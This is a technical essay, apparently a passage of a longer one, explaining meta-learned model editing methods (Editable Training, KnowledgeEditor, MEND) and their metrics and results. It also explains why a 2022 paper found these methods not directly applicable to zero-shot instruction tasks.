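# Meta-learned correction of errors in trained neural networks, and why it does not directly carry over to unseen tasks given only by instructions

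## Two problems: correcting a known error and performing a new task from a description

Model editing changes what a trained neural network outputs for particular inputs without retraining it from scratch. Some methods first train a system on many sample corrections, so that a new correction later takes only one or a few steps. Instruction tuning, a separate line of work, produces language models that carry out a task from a written description. In *Boosting Natural Language Generation from Instructions with Meta-Learning*, the Microsoft researchers Deb, Zheng and Awadallah (2022) adapted a design from model editing to read instructions. They remarked, in half a sentence, that two existing methods for correcting errors do not directly apply to new tasks that come with instructions only.

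*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the first problem, correcting a known error. A question-answering model answered "Theresa May" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" when the right answer was Boris Johnson. The person correcting the model has one question and its right answer. They want the model to give the new answer to "Who is the UK PM?" as well, and to keep its other answers the same.

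In the title example, title writing was not among the model's training tasks. A user types "Write a title for this article" and pastes in the article, but nobody supplies a title. Deb and colleagues included a similar task in their tests, after keeping all title-writing tasks out of training. Current assistants write titles without trouble, so the example stands for any kind of task that a given model's training left out.

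The correction example provides the right output and needs a narrow change, whereas the title example provides no right output and needs a change that works for any article someone might paste.

### Training, and why one correction disturbs other answers

A neural network uses its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to turn an input into an output. Large language models have billions of weights. The output is usually a probability for each possible answer. Training needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the right one. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy (Ren, 2025, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*). When an input x has a single right answer y, cross-entropy is −log p(y|x). If the right answer is "Boris Johnson" and the model gives it a probability of 5%, the loss is about 3.0; at 90% it is about 0.1.

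The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance the opposite way:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and α for the step size. Training repeats this step over a large dataset. Fine-tuning continues training from already trained weights on new data, and the gradient from one correction is called its fine-tuning gradient.

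The obvious correction, fine-tuning the model on the one question until it answers "Boris Johnson", can spoil its answers to other questions. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can happen because, in most architectures, the prediction for one input depends on all the parameters. If g is the gradient of the loss on the corrected question and h is the gradient on some other question, a small step along −αg changes the loss on the other question by roughly −α(g·h). That product is zero only when the two gradients are at right angles, which ordinary training does nothing to ensure. Ren's thesis analyses this kind of influence and traces it to the similarity of the two examples and to how far the prediction on the corrected one was from its target.

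Sinitsin and colleagues measured the damage on an image classifier with a test error of 6.3%. They made 1,000 separate edits, each forcing the classifier to give one test image a randomly chosen label. Plain gradient descent needed between three and four steps on average, and these changed the error rate over the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points. Most of the harm fell on images of the same class as the edited one. The best update rule they tried reduced the change to 1.77 points, while the popular Adam optimiser increased it to 19.4. Most of the random labels were wrong, so correcting a real error may well do less harm.

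Training a language model on one new text can also change its answers about other subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also offered vermilion as a colour for polluted water, sand and human skin. When the repetitions were spaced out, three presentations of a text were enough to produce this pattern. The effect was much weaker, but still present, on unrelated themes such as countries or jobs. The researchers could predict its size from how low a probability the model gave the key word before training, but they could not explain the mechanism.

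Fine-tuning on a single example can also correct the error too narrowly. Mitchell and colleagues note that it tends to overfit, so the model gives the new answer to the exact wording it trained on but may not give it when the question is rephrased.

Fine-tuning's poor reputation is partly undeserved, however. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that earlier studies had trained on each correction until the model memorised it before moving to the next, so later corrections overwrote earlier ones. When they instead cycled repeatedly through all 1,000 corrections, the success rate of one fine-tuning method on an eight-billion-parameter model rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Averaging the gradient over small batches then reduced the harm to general abilities, and with a careful choice of which weights to tune, their method sustained 100,000 edits.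 This helps when there are many corrections to make, but a single correction, such as the name of the prime minister, leaves nothing to average over. The repaired procedure also handled paraphrases poorly, and in one test it got 99.9% of the edited questions right but only 35% of their rewordings.

### What counts as a good edit

Researchers have settled on a few terms for these successes and failures. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, define an edit pair as an input and a desired output that the model does not yet give. The desired output is called the target label, even when it is text, and the network before editing is called the base model. Reliability means that the edited model gives the target label on the edited input. Generality means that it also answers correctly on equivalent inputs, such as paraphrases, and locality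 means that its behaviour on unrelated inputs does not change.

All of these appear in Mitchell and colleagues' own run of the correction example. Before making this edit, their method had already corrected the model's answer to a question about India's prime minister.

| Question | Before | After | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? (the edited input) | Theresa May | Boris Johnson | Reliability |
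| Who is the UK PM? | Theresa May | Boris Johnson | Generality |
| Who is the prime minister of India? | Narendra Modi | Narendra Modi | Locality |

The small base model got only about a quarter of its benchmark right, so finding a locality question that it already answered correctly required a search.

Drawdown is the performance a model loses on other inputs after an edit. Papers define it differently, so their figures are not always comparable. Sinitsin and colleagues report the change in classification error. Mitchell and colleagues report the fall in accuracy or, for models that continue a text, the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next words. Mazzia and colleagues divide the fall in accuracy by the starting accuracy. A fall from 80% to 76% is a drawdown of four points under the first two definitions and 5% under the third.

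Accuracy misses some changes altogether. After Mitchell and colleagues corrected the name of Mexico's president, the model gave the same name for the vice president. It had been wrong about the vice president before, with a different name, so its accuracy did not move, yet its behaviour plainly did. For this reason both groups train for locality with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole probability distributions:

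KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The sum is over all possible answers y, where p is the base model's probabilities and q is the edited model's. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model gave one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, and after an edit it gives them 60% and 40%. The top answer is the same, so accuracy does not change, but the divergence is about 0.23.

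### Meta-learning: an inner loop and an outer loop

If ordinary fine-tuning makes clumsy corrections, one response is to train specifically for making corrections. This is a case of meta-learning, in which a system trains on many small learning problems so that it can solve new ones of the same kind quickly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the standard example, MAML, which searches for starting weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to perform well on a new task.

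The inner loop adapts to one problem. It takes a task i, computes the loss on a handful of its examples (K of them), and makes an ordinary gradient step from the shared starting weights θ:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop improves the adapting. It tests the adapted weights θᵢ′ on fresh examples from the same task, adds up the losses over a batch of tasks, and moves the starting weights so that the next round of adapting will turn out better:

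θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

In this second formula, the gradient is taken with respect to θ, the weights before adaptation, but the loss is computed with the adapted weights, so the calculation has to pass back through the inner step. By the chain rule, each task contributes (I − αHᵢ)∇Lᵢ(θᵢ′), where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ holds the second derivatives of the inner loss. Finn and colleagues call this a gradient through a gradient. It requires an extra backward pass through the network, and they also tried leaving out the second derivatives to reduce computation.

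Model editing fits the scheme if each "task" is a single correction. The inner loop applies the edit. The outer loop checks whether the answer is now right and unrelated answers are unchanged, then adjusts the parameters being trained. Sinitsin and colleagues train the base model itself so that ordinary gradient steps can correct an error without changing unrelated answers. KnowledgeEditor, by De Cao and colleagues (2021), and MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, train only a separate network that shapes the update.

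MAML could adapt to title writing if its inner loop were given a few articles that already have titles, but the formula has no term for the instruction "Write a title for this article."

### Networks that output weights

That separate network is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, or changes to them. In *HyperNetworks*, Ha, Dai and Le (2016) trained such networks end to end for image recognition and for sequence tasks such as translation. A hypernetwork that turns an edit pair into a change to the base model's weights is a learned editor. Hypernetworks can also take other inputs, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists task descriptions, class identities and random noise among them. In principle, then, a hypernetwork could handle both examples.

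A single weight matrix in a large model may have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million entries, and a network with that many outputs for every matrix would be impractically large. Low-rank updates avoid this problem. Multiplying a column of 10,000 numbers by a row of 10,000 numbers fills the entire matrix from just 20,000 values. Such a matrix has rank 1, and the sum of r of them has rank at most r. Fine-tuning gradients already have this form. If a layer multiplies its input u by the matrix W, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the result, then the gradient for W is the product δuᵀ. For text, the gradient is the sum of one such product per token (a word or piece of a word). MEND works on u and δ, so it never needs the full matrix as an input.

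Adapters also avoid retraining the whole model. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a frozen model to specialise it for some purpose. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a trained low-rank matrix to a layer's existing weights.

### Instruction tuning and the remark of 2022

Instruction tuning is another approach to new tasks. Developers train one model on many tasks at once, putting each task's instruction in the prompt before the input. They then give the model an instruction for an unseen task, meaning a kind of task absent from training, and it answers with its weights unchanged. This is called zero-shot performance because the model was trained on no labelled examples of the task. Deb and colleagues, who call instruction tuning multi-task instructional learning (MTIL), used Natural Instructions V2, a collection of more than 1,600 tasks with instructions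 drawn from the guidelines for human annotators. They trained on up to 916 tasks and held out 33, all summarisation or title generation, for their strictest test.

In a survey of related work, they write that the meta-learning methods of Sinitsin and colleagues and of Mitchell and colleagues are "not directly applicable for MTIL in a zero-shot setting". They do not say this of KnowledgeEditor, whose architecture they adapted for their own hypernetwork. They come closest to giving a reason later, when they explain why their version omits the fine-tuning gradient that KnowledgeEditor used: "during test time, the target labels are not available."

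This is correct but incomplete. Without a title there is no loss, and so no gradient for an editor to reshape. But one might make up for the missing label, for instance by having the model draft a title and using the draft as the target. A label also might not be enough, because an editor trained to leave unrelated behaviour alone may be poorly suited to a change as broad as learning to write titles.

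The researchers' own tests did include some labels. Their most detailed instructions contain a worked example, an input with its correct output, which has the form of an edit pair.

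## Training a network so that it can be corrected later

Editable Training, the older of the two methods that Deb and colleagues set aside, changes the network before anyone has found an error in it. The name comes from Sinitsin and colleagues, but later papers mostly call the method ENN, after the title *Editable Neural Networks*. Once someone finds an error, they correct it with ordinary gradient descent on one example.

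Sinitsin and colleagues were satisfied with neither of the two other remedies practitioners had at the time. Retraining on the original data plus the corrected examples requires repeating the whole training run. A lookup table that overrides the network on known bad inputs is simple, but it misses the same object seen from another angle or the same question in other words. Mazzia and colleagues credit Editable Training with the first use of meta-learning for this problem.

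### The edit as a constraint

An edit starts from a function of the weights, lₑ, which the edited weights must bring down to zero. For a classifier it is:

lₑ(θ) = max log p(y|x, θ) − log p(y_ref|x, θ)

Here x is the input to correct, y_ref is the target label, and the maximum runs over all possible labels. Since those include the target label, lₑ is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the target label is the most probable answer. Suppose the question-answering model gives "Theresa May" 60% and the target, "Boris Johnson", 5%. Then lₑ is log(60/5), or about 2.5. If a gradient step changes these probabilities to 45% and 40%, lₑ drops to 0.12. If another step makes "Boris Johnson" the most probable answer at 50%, lₑ is zero and the edit is finished. The cross-entropy loss would still be about 0.7, and further training on it would keep changing the weights.

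The editor repeats this step until it succeeds or has used up its allowance of k steps:

Edit(θ, k) = θ, if lₑ(θ) ≤ 0 or k = 0

Edit(θ, k) = Edit(θ − α∇lₑ(θ), k − 1), otherwise

Sinitsin and colleagues set three requirements for an editor: reliability, locality, and efficiency in time and memory. They do not require generality, and the training objective does not directly reward it.

In the formula for the editor, lₑ can be any differentiable function of the weights, so it doesn't have to contain a label. In all of the experiments, however, the constraint contains a target label, either a class or a translated sentence.

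### Training through the edit

Each step of the editor is a differentiable calculation, so training can work back through the edit to the starting weights, as MAML does. For two steps of plain gradient descent, from θ₀ to θ₁ to θ₂, the chain rule gives:

∇ lₑ(θ₂) with respect to θ₀ = (I − αH₀)(I − αH₁)∇lₑ(θ₂)

H₀ and H₁ contain the second derivatives of lₑ at θ₀ and θ₁. Each further step adds another factor, and the computer must store the intermediate results of every step until it has worked back through them.

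One round of training runs as follows. The program draws an ordinary batch of training data and also an edit pair, applies the editor to obtain the edited weights θ̂, and then computes a sum of three losses:

L(θ) = L_base(θ) + c_edit · L_edit(θ) + c_loc · L_loc(θ)

L_base is the normal loss for the network's task, computed before the edit. L_edit is max(0, lₑ(θ̂)), which is positive only if the edit has failed after k steps. L_loc is the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after the edit, averaged over ordinary inputs. Gradient descent on the sum adjusts both θ and the editor's step size, which Sinitsin and colleagues treat as a learnable parameter.

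Raising c_edit makes edits more dependable but lowers task accuracy or locality. Raising c_loc keeps other answers steadier but lowers task accuracy, and in the experiments each edit also took more steps. Neither loss is much use without the other. A network that no gradient step could change would have perfect locality but be impossible to correct, while a network that gave the target label to every input after an edit would have an edit loss of zero. Sinitsin and colleagues found that sufficiently small values of both coefficients did not hurt the main task. They attribute this to spare capacity, since most networks have more weights than their task needs.

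### What the training gains on small images

Their most detailed experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. During training, each edit pair was a training image with a label drawn at random from the ten classes, and the editor could take up to ten steps. Because the labels were random, nobody needed to know which errors the network would make or collect corrections in advance. The researchers then tested the network by making the 1,000 separate edits described earlier.

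Before trying Editable Training, the researchers looked for the best way to edit an ordinary network. The 1.77 points reported earlier came from the update rule RMSProp, which divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so that every weight moves by about the same amount on the first step. RProp, which uses only the sign of each gradient, did nearly as well at 1.99 points. Momentum, which accumulates a running direction over many steps, did worse at 2.42, probably because an edit ends before the running direction has become informative. Adam did worst, probably for the same reason. The tuning procedure switched Adam's momentum off altogether, which turns it into RMSProp, so the researchers had to forbid this to have a separate result to report.

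The loss also depended on which layers were edited. ResNet-18 has four successive groups of layers between its first and last layers. With RMSProp, editing only the first group caused a loss of 22.8 points, compared with 2.29 for editing the whole network and 1.77 for editing only the third group.

| Training | Way of editing | Test error before edit | Drawdown (points) | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
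| Ordinary | Gradient descent, whole network | 6.30% | 3.80 | 98.8% |
| Ordinary | RMSProp, third group | 6.30% | 1.77 | 100% |
| Ordinary | RMSProp with elastic weight consolidation | 6.30% | 1.24 | 98.1% |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.01 | Gradient descent, whole network | 6.34% | 1.42 | 100% |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.01 | RMSProp, third group | 6.31% | 0.86 | 100% |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.1 | RMSProp, third group | 7.19% | 0.65 | 100% |
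| Editable, condition vector | Added vector, no gradient steps | 6.33% | 1.06 | 98.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, 10 | Relabelling neighbours | 6.36% | 1.76 | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours, 100 | Relabelling neighbours | 7.04% | 1.05 | 100% |

Editable Training reduced the drawdown from 1.77 points to 0.86, while test error went from 6.30% to 6.31%. Training took about 2.5 times as long, even with the time saved by editing only the third group. Edits took 4.13 steps on average, up from 3.11.

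The stronger locality weight seems to be a poor tradeoff, since it cuts the drawdown by another 0.21 points but raises the error before any edit by 0.88 points. If every change counts as added error, the error after one edit is about 7.2% with the weaker weight and 7.8% with the stronger one, compared with 8.1% for the ordinary network edited with RMSProp alone.

A better update rule and a better choice of layers, without meta-learning, accounted for more than half of the total improvement from 3.8 points to 0.86. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes moving weights that matter to the original task, improved the ordinary network further, to 1.24 points, although 19 of the 1,000 edits failed. The error after an edit was then about 7.5%, lower than Editable Training achieved with the stronger locality weight. The benefit that requires retraining is therefore real but smaller than the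 comparison with plain gradient descent suggests.

The nearest-neighbour baseline classifies an image by finding the stored training images with the most similar internal representations. To edit it, the researchers changed the labels of those neighbours until the prediction was correct. With ten neighbours, this worked about as well as editing an ordinary network with RMSProp. With a hundred, it caused less drawdown, but the error was higher even before any edits.

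For the condition-vector variant, Sinitsin and colleagues trained an extra component that takes the edited image and its target class and outputs a vector, which the network then adds to its internal activations for every later input. Training used the same edit and locality losses, but making an edit involved no gradient. The result, 1.06 points, was almost as good as the gradient version's, and they considered the method simpler to implement. It still depends on the target label, which it looks up in a table with one entry per class.

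To compare how edits spread in the two kinds of network, they also recorded how much each of 4,500 edits changed the predictions on each of the 10,000 test images. In the ordinary network, edits to images of the same class had similar effects, while in the editable network the effects depended on both the original class and the target class. They suggest that the training produces representations in which an edit disturbs other images of the original class less, which would fit the lower drawdown, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

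### Larger networks, real errors and translation

Because few people would retrain a large network from scratch just to make it editable, Sinitsin and colleagues also used the editable objective to fine-tune networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They replaced the usual task loss with the KL divergence from the original network's predictions, to keep the fine-tuned network close to the original. The fine-tuning took under 48 hours on a single consumer graphics card, and each later edit took less than 150 milliseconds.

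The outcome depended heavily on which layers were edited. Editing an existing group of layers in ResNet-18 hardly changed drawdown, which went from 3.89 points to 3.78. Adding a new layer near the end of the network and editing only that layer gave a drawdown of 0.57 points. Part of this improvement came from training the network to imitate its former self. Without any editing losses, that training reduced drawdown with the new layer to 2.80 points and also slightly lowered the test error. In DenseNet-169, a deeper network, drawdown was 1.67 points with imitation alone and 0.96 with Editable Training.

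All these edits made the network output random labels, but real corrections are rarely so arbitrary. For example, a network is more likely to mistake a bird for a plane than for a truck. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 "natural adversarial examples", unaltered photographs that are especially hard for networks to classify, and this time edited the network towards each photograph's true label. The pre-trained network got fewer than 1% right, though the true label was usually among its hundred most probable answers.

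Drawdown over 50,000 other photographs was 4.54 points for the pre-trained network, 1.62 after imitation alone and 0.31 after Editable Training with random labels. It fell to 0.15 when the training labels were sampled so that the network ranked them about as improbable as the true labels of hard photographs. That is 73 changed results, compared with some 2,270 for the pre-trained network. Training on 6,500 actual hard photographs did no better, at 0.17. Knowing roughly how wrong a network tends to be therefore seems enough to prepare it for correction, without examples of the errors themselves.

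Sinitsin and colleagues made one check of whether edits generalize, pairing each hard photograph with the most similar image in the test set. They edited the network on altered versions of the photograph, then tested it on altered versions of its partner. The network gave the partner the new label about 86% of the time. They report no comparable figure for an ordinary network, so it is hard to say how much the special training contributed. Similar images can also belong to different classes, in which case the new label would be wrong for the partner.

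The last experiment edited a German-to-English translation model. A sentence has too many possible translations to compare them all, so an edit counted as successful when the target translation became more probable than a collected set of alternatives. During training, these alternatives were the 32 most likely translations from a normally trained model. The target translations were sampled from the same model with some added randomness. The ordinary and editable models had nearly the same BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, at 34.77 and 34.80. An edit lowered the score by 0.76 points for the ordinary model and 0.35 for the editable one. A smaller step size reduced the editable model's drop to 0.17 points but raised the number of steps from about three to 5.5. The published comparison doesn't include an ordinary model with the smaller step size, so the step size alone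 may explain some of that last improvement.

### Retraining before there is anything to correct

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) object that Editable Training requires expensive, specialised training of the network itself. They accept that this was feasible for a translation model but consider it a problem for a large pre-trained language model. The ImageNet results partly answer this objection by showing that fine-tuning an existing network can be enough. However, each network someone wants to make editable still needs that further training, even though it may never need a correction.

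Mitchell and colleagues add that such a network may answer differently from the original before anyone has edited it. The CIFAR-10 result does not rule this out, because two networks with error rates of 6.30% and 6.31% can disagree on many images if they get different ones wrong. Fine-tuning towards the original network's predictions addresses the problem more directly, but it can only make the predictions similar, not identical. This is a drawback for an operator who has already tested a model thoroughly or who relies on its exact probabilities. De Cao and colleagues make this point about edits in general, and it applies at least as strongly to a change made before any edit.

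The same concern applies to how the experiments measured locality. Sinitsin and colleagues define locality by how many predictions change, but they report drawdown, which is the change in the error rate. Drawdown misses a switch from one wrong answer to another, as with Mexico's vice president, and a new error can cancel out a newly correct answer. De Cao and colleagues criticise the paper for not measuring how many of the original predictions stay the same, or how consistent predictions are across equivalent inputs. On consistency, they overlook the test with paired photographs, though that test was hardly thorough.

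### Memory

Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons why ENN needs so much memory on language models. Training works back through the edit, which requires computing gradients through gradients. It also keeps a copy of the original model for comparison. Even when the edit changes only the last layer, training adjusts all the earlier layers to make the last layer's gradient useful, so it must store activations and gradients for the entire network. Mitchell and colleagues could not run ENN on any of their four large models, the smallest of which had 2.7 billion parameters.

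They were limited to one graphics card and used their own implementation without the usual memory-saving techniques, so the obstacle is partly an engineering problem. On the other hand, they had already made the method less demanding by allowing one editing step where the original allowed up to ten. They also point out that any version would need a fairly large amount of memory because it has to hold a second copy of the model.

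Mitchell and colleagues got good results with ENN on small language models. They measured edit success as combined accuracy on the edited input and equivalent inputs, so the figure includes generality. ENN scored 99% on both fact-checking and question answering, while plain fine-tuning scored 76% and 96%. On continuing a passage of text, ENN scored 93%, their own editor, MEND, scored 86%, and fine-tuning scored 29%. These results are for single corrections to models of 82 to 139 million parameters. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* that ENN did much worse when making ten corrections at once.

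### A penalty is not a guarantee

De Cao and colleagues also argue that the objective penalises the edited network for departing from the original but does not forbid it. The editor checks after every step whether the target label now has the highest score, so a failed edit is easy to notice, but it never checks whether other answers have changed. Locality therefore depends entirely on what the network learned during training. It learned this from an average over sampled inputs, which can be small even when the answers for a few inputs change drastically.

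Their own method starts with a strict limit on how far predictions may move, but the exact problem is intractable, so in practice they replace the limit with an adjustable penalty and estimate it from samples. Their criticism of Editable Training is fair, but it also applies to most trained editors, including their own. Anyone who needs to be sure about particular answers has to test them after the edit.

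They also complain that the method is sensitive to its settings, and results in the original paper support this. The best locality weight was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for translation. Even raising it to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 noticeably reduced accuracy, and choosing the wrong layer almost eliminated the ImageNet gain with ResNet-18.

The settings may also explain a poor result that Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Gradient Rewiring for Editable Graph Neural Network Training*. They tried ENN on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using information from neighbouring nodes, and concluded that it does markedly worse than plain gradient descent. In one case every edit succeeded under both methods, but accuracy fell by 5 points with gradient descent and by 81 with ENN. So large a drop suggests that the preparatory training had gone wrong, and Jiang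 and colleagues say this training lasted only "a few steps". Their table also gives identical ENN figures for two different architectures, and on one dataset, Flickr, ENN did better than gradient descent. The experiment is better evidence that ENN is easy to get wrong than that it cannot work on graphs.

Later researchers kept the losses and mostly stopped training the base model. *EMSEdit* (2025) describes meta-learning-based editing as training a hypernetwork to convert fine-tuning gradients into weight updates, with a loss for the edit plus a weighted loss for locality. *MetaKE* (2026) still combines the log-probability of the target output with a KL divergence from the pre-edit model, computed on a short prompt about the subject of the corrected fact.

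## Learned editors that reshape the gradient: KnowledgeEditor and MEND

KnowledgeEditor and MEND, both from 2021, leave the base model unchanged until there is an error to correct. They train an editor in advance to reshape the fine-tuning gradient. Mitchell and colleagues call this extrinsic editability, as opposed to ENN's intrinsic editability, which lies in the base model's own weights. They add that one editor could, in theory, serve several base models, which would spread the compute used to train it across them.

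### KnowledgeEditor's training problem

De Cao and colleagues give their editor three pieces of text: the input x, the model's present answer y, and the answer a that should replace it. In the running example these are the question about the UK's prime minister, "Theresa May" and "Boris Johnson". The editor g, whose own weights are φ, outputs a change to the base model's weights θ:

θ′ = θ + g(x, y, a; φ)

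Training looks for editor weights φ that solve a constrained problem:

minimise Σ L(θ′; x̂, a) over all x̂ in P(x), subject to C(θ, θ′) ≤ m

P(x) contains the input x and any available paraphrases of it. L is the edited model's loss on the target answer a. C is the sum of the KL divergences between the original and edited models' predictions on other inputs, and the margin m is the upper limit on C. The paraphrases are used only in the loss and are never given to the editor, so training rewards edits made from one wording that also work on others. Someone making a correction later needs to supply only one wording.

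The adjustable penalty that replaces this limit in practice uses a multiplier λ:

minimise over φ, maximise over λ ≥ 0: Σ L(θ′; x̂, a) + λ(C − m)

Training raises λ, the weight of the penalty for disturbing other answers, when the edits disturb them by more than m allows, and lowers it when the edits stay within the limit. ENN's locality weight, by contrast, is a fixed number that someone has to choose. KnowledgeEditor still needs a choice of m, but the researchers start with a loose limit and tighten it as the editor improves, multiplying m by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of edits succeed. For fact-checking, they lowered m from 0.1 to 0.001, which takes about 21 reductions.

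### The update formula

KnowledgeEditor outputs a few vectors for each weight matrix and combines them with the gradient. It joins x, y and a into one text, with separators between them, and an LSTM, a recurrent network, reads this text in both directions. A small network condenses the result into one vector. From that vector, five more small networks compute four vectors and a single number η for a given weight matrix W. If G is the fine-tuning gradient for W, the change is:

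ΔW = σ(η) · (S ⊙ G + B), with S = s₁s₂ᵀ and B = b₁b₂ᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so S scales each entry of the gradient. B is a bias that the editor adds regardless of the gradient. The function σ turns η into a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a gate, so the matrix barely changes when this number is near 0. A softmax makes the entries of s₁ and b₁ positive with a sum of one, but the entries of s₂ and b₂ can have either sign. This matters because the formula adds the gradient, whereas ordinary training subtracts it, so an entry of S has to be negative for the step to go downhill.

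The models in the experiments had many 768-by-768 matrices. For each of these, the editor outputs 3,073 numbers to determine the change in 589,824 weights. This makes the edits less precise. Multiplying by S rescales whole rows and columns of the gradient, so the editor can suppress a row but cannot freely pick out one weight within it. The editor itself is still large, with 54 million weights for a base model of 110 million and 67 million for one of 139 million.

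KnowledgeEditor needs the gradient to work well. In a footnote, De Cao and colleagues say that a version without it "converges far too slowly". Their appendix reports that this version took about ten times as long to reach the same accuracy on fact-checking. On question answering, it never got more than 75% of its edits to succeed while keeping more than half of the other answers. De Cao and colleagues explain that the gradient shows which weights would make the new answer more likely, which the editor would otherwise have to work out from the text. The version without the gradient still read the new answer a, so the experiment measures only what the gradient adds when the target label is available.

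KnowledgeEditor does more than follow the gradient. The cosine similarity between two updates is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Fine-tuning's updates had a similarity of 0.45 with the gradient, while KnowledgeEditor's had about −0.02. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the editor may have turned the gradient towards a direction that preserves other knowledge, or that similarities may shrink towards zero when there are so many weights. But the updates from two versions of the editor, one trained with paraphrases and one without, had a similarity of 0.18, so the number of weights cannot be the whole explanation.

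### KnowledgeEditor's results

De Cao and colleagues tested the editor on two small language models. BERT-base judged whether factual claims were true, and BART-base answered questions from memory. The values in the table are percentages.

| Task | Method | Gives the new answer | Keeps its other answers | Gives the new answer to paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Fine-tuning, first layer | 100.0 | 99.4 | 42.2 |
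| Fact-checking | Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 87.0 | 95.6 |
| Fact-checking | KnowledgeEditor | 98.8 | 98.1 | 82.7 |
| Fact-checking | KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 98.5 | 98.6 | 95.3 |
| Question answering | Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.7 | 91.4 | 93.6 |
| Question answering | Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 67.6 | 98.8 |
| Question answering | KnowledgeEditor | 94.7 | 98.7 | 92.1 |
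| Question answering | KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 94.1 | 98.6 | 94.5 |

Fine-tuning succeeds nearly every time because it repeats its step up to 100 times, until the answer changes, whereas KnowledgeEditor makes a single update. When the paraphrase-trained version was also allowed to repeat its update, its success rate reached 100% on fact-checking and 99.6% on question answering.

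KnowledgeEditor's advantage over fine-tuning only the first layer depends on the task. On fact-checking, fine-tuning changed very few other answers but usually failed on paraphrases, so the editor's advantage is generality. On question answering, fine-tuning made more edits succeed than KnowledgeEditor did and handled paraphrases about as well. The editor's advantage there is locality, because the paraphrase-trained version changed 1.4% of other answers, while fine-tuning changed almost 9%.

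De Cao and colleagues also trained a version that limited how far the weights moved rather than how far the predictions moved. On both tasks, 99.1% of its edits succeeded, but it kept only 45% of the other answers on fact-checking, which has just two possible answers, and 47% on question answering. A small change in the weights can evidently change behaviour a lot, which is a good argument for measuring locality by a model's outputs.

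The edits in these tests were somewhat artificial. For fact-checking, the researchers reversed the model's verdicts. Because the model was right 77% of the time, most edits must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. For question answering, the new answers came from the model's own list of likely alternatives, so the editor did not have to install any answer to which the model gave a very low probability. The researchers also dropped machine-generated paraphrases that the unedited model answered differently from the original wording.

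### Why the gradient for one example is an outer product

KnowledgeEditor uses the gradient to build its update, but the network that computes the scale and the bias does not take the gradient as input. In MEND, short for Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition, the gradient is the editor's only input. Processing every entry of the gradient would be impossible at scale. For a d × d weight matrix, even a simple linear editor that took all d² entries as input and output only two vectors of length d would need 2d³ weights, which is two trillion for a single matrix of width 10,000.

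MEND avoids the problem because the gradient contains far fewer independent numbers than entries. Suppose a layer multiplies its input u by the matrix W to get z = Wu. Each entry of z is a sum:

zᵢ = Wᵢ₁u₁ + Wᵢ₂u₂ + Wᵢ₃u₃ + …

The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through zᵢ. If Wᵢⱼ grows by a small amount, zᵢ grows by uⱼ times that amount. If δᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with zᵢ, the chain rule gives:

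∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢuⱼ

So the whole gradient is δuᵀ, the multiplication table of two vectors, which mathematicians call an outer product. Take u = (1, 2, 3) and δ = (0.5, −1):

| | u₁ = 1 | u₂ = 2 | u₃ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| δ₂ = −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

We can check one entry by raising the weight in the first row and second column by 0.01. This raises z₁ by 0.02 and the loss by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, a rate of 1, as in the table.

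Here five numbers determine six entries, which saves almost nothing, but at a width of 10,000 the editor reads 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. Ordinary training already computes both vectors, u in the forward pass and δ in the backward pass.

For text, MEND transforms each token's pair of vectors separately and sums the results, so the final update can have a rank of ten or even a hundred, depending on the text's length.

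### What an editor can achieve by changing two vectors

For each pair, MEND's editor outputs two new vectors, u′ and δ′, of the same lengths as the old ones. The edited matrix is W′ = W − αδ′u′ᵀ, where α is a step size. To see what this does, give the edited layer some other input v:

W′v = Wv − α(u′ · v)δ′

For an input v, the edit moves the layer's output along δ′ by an amount proportional to u′ · v, so u′ determines which inputs the edit affects.

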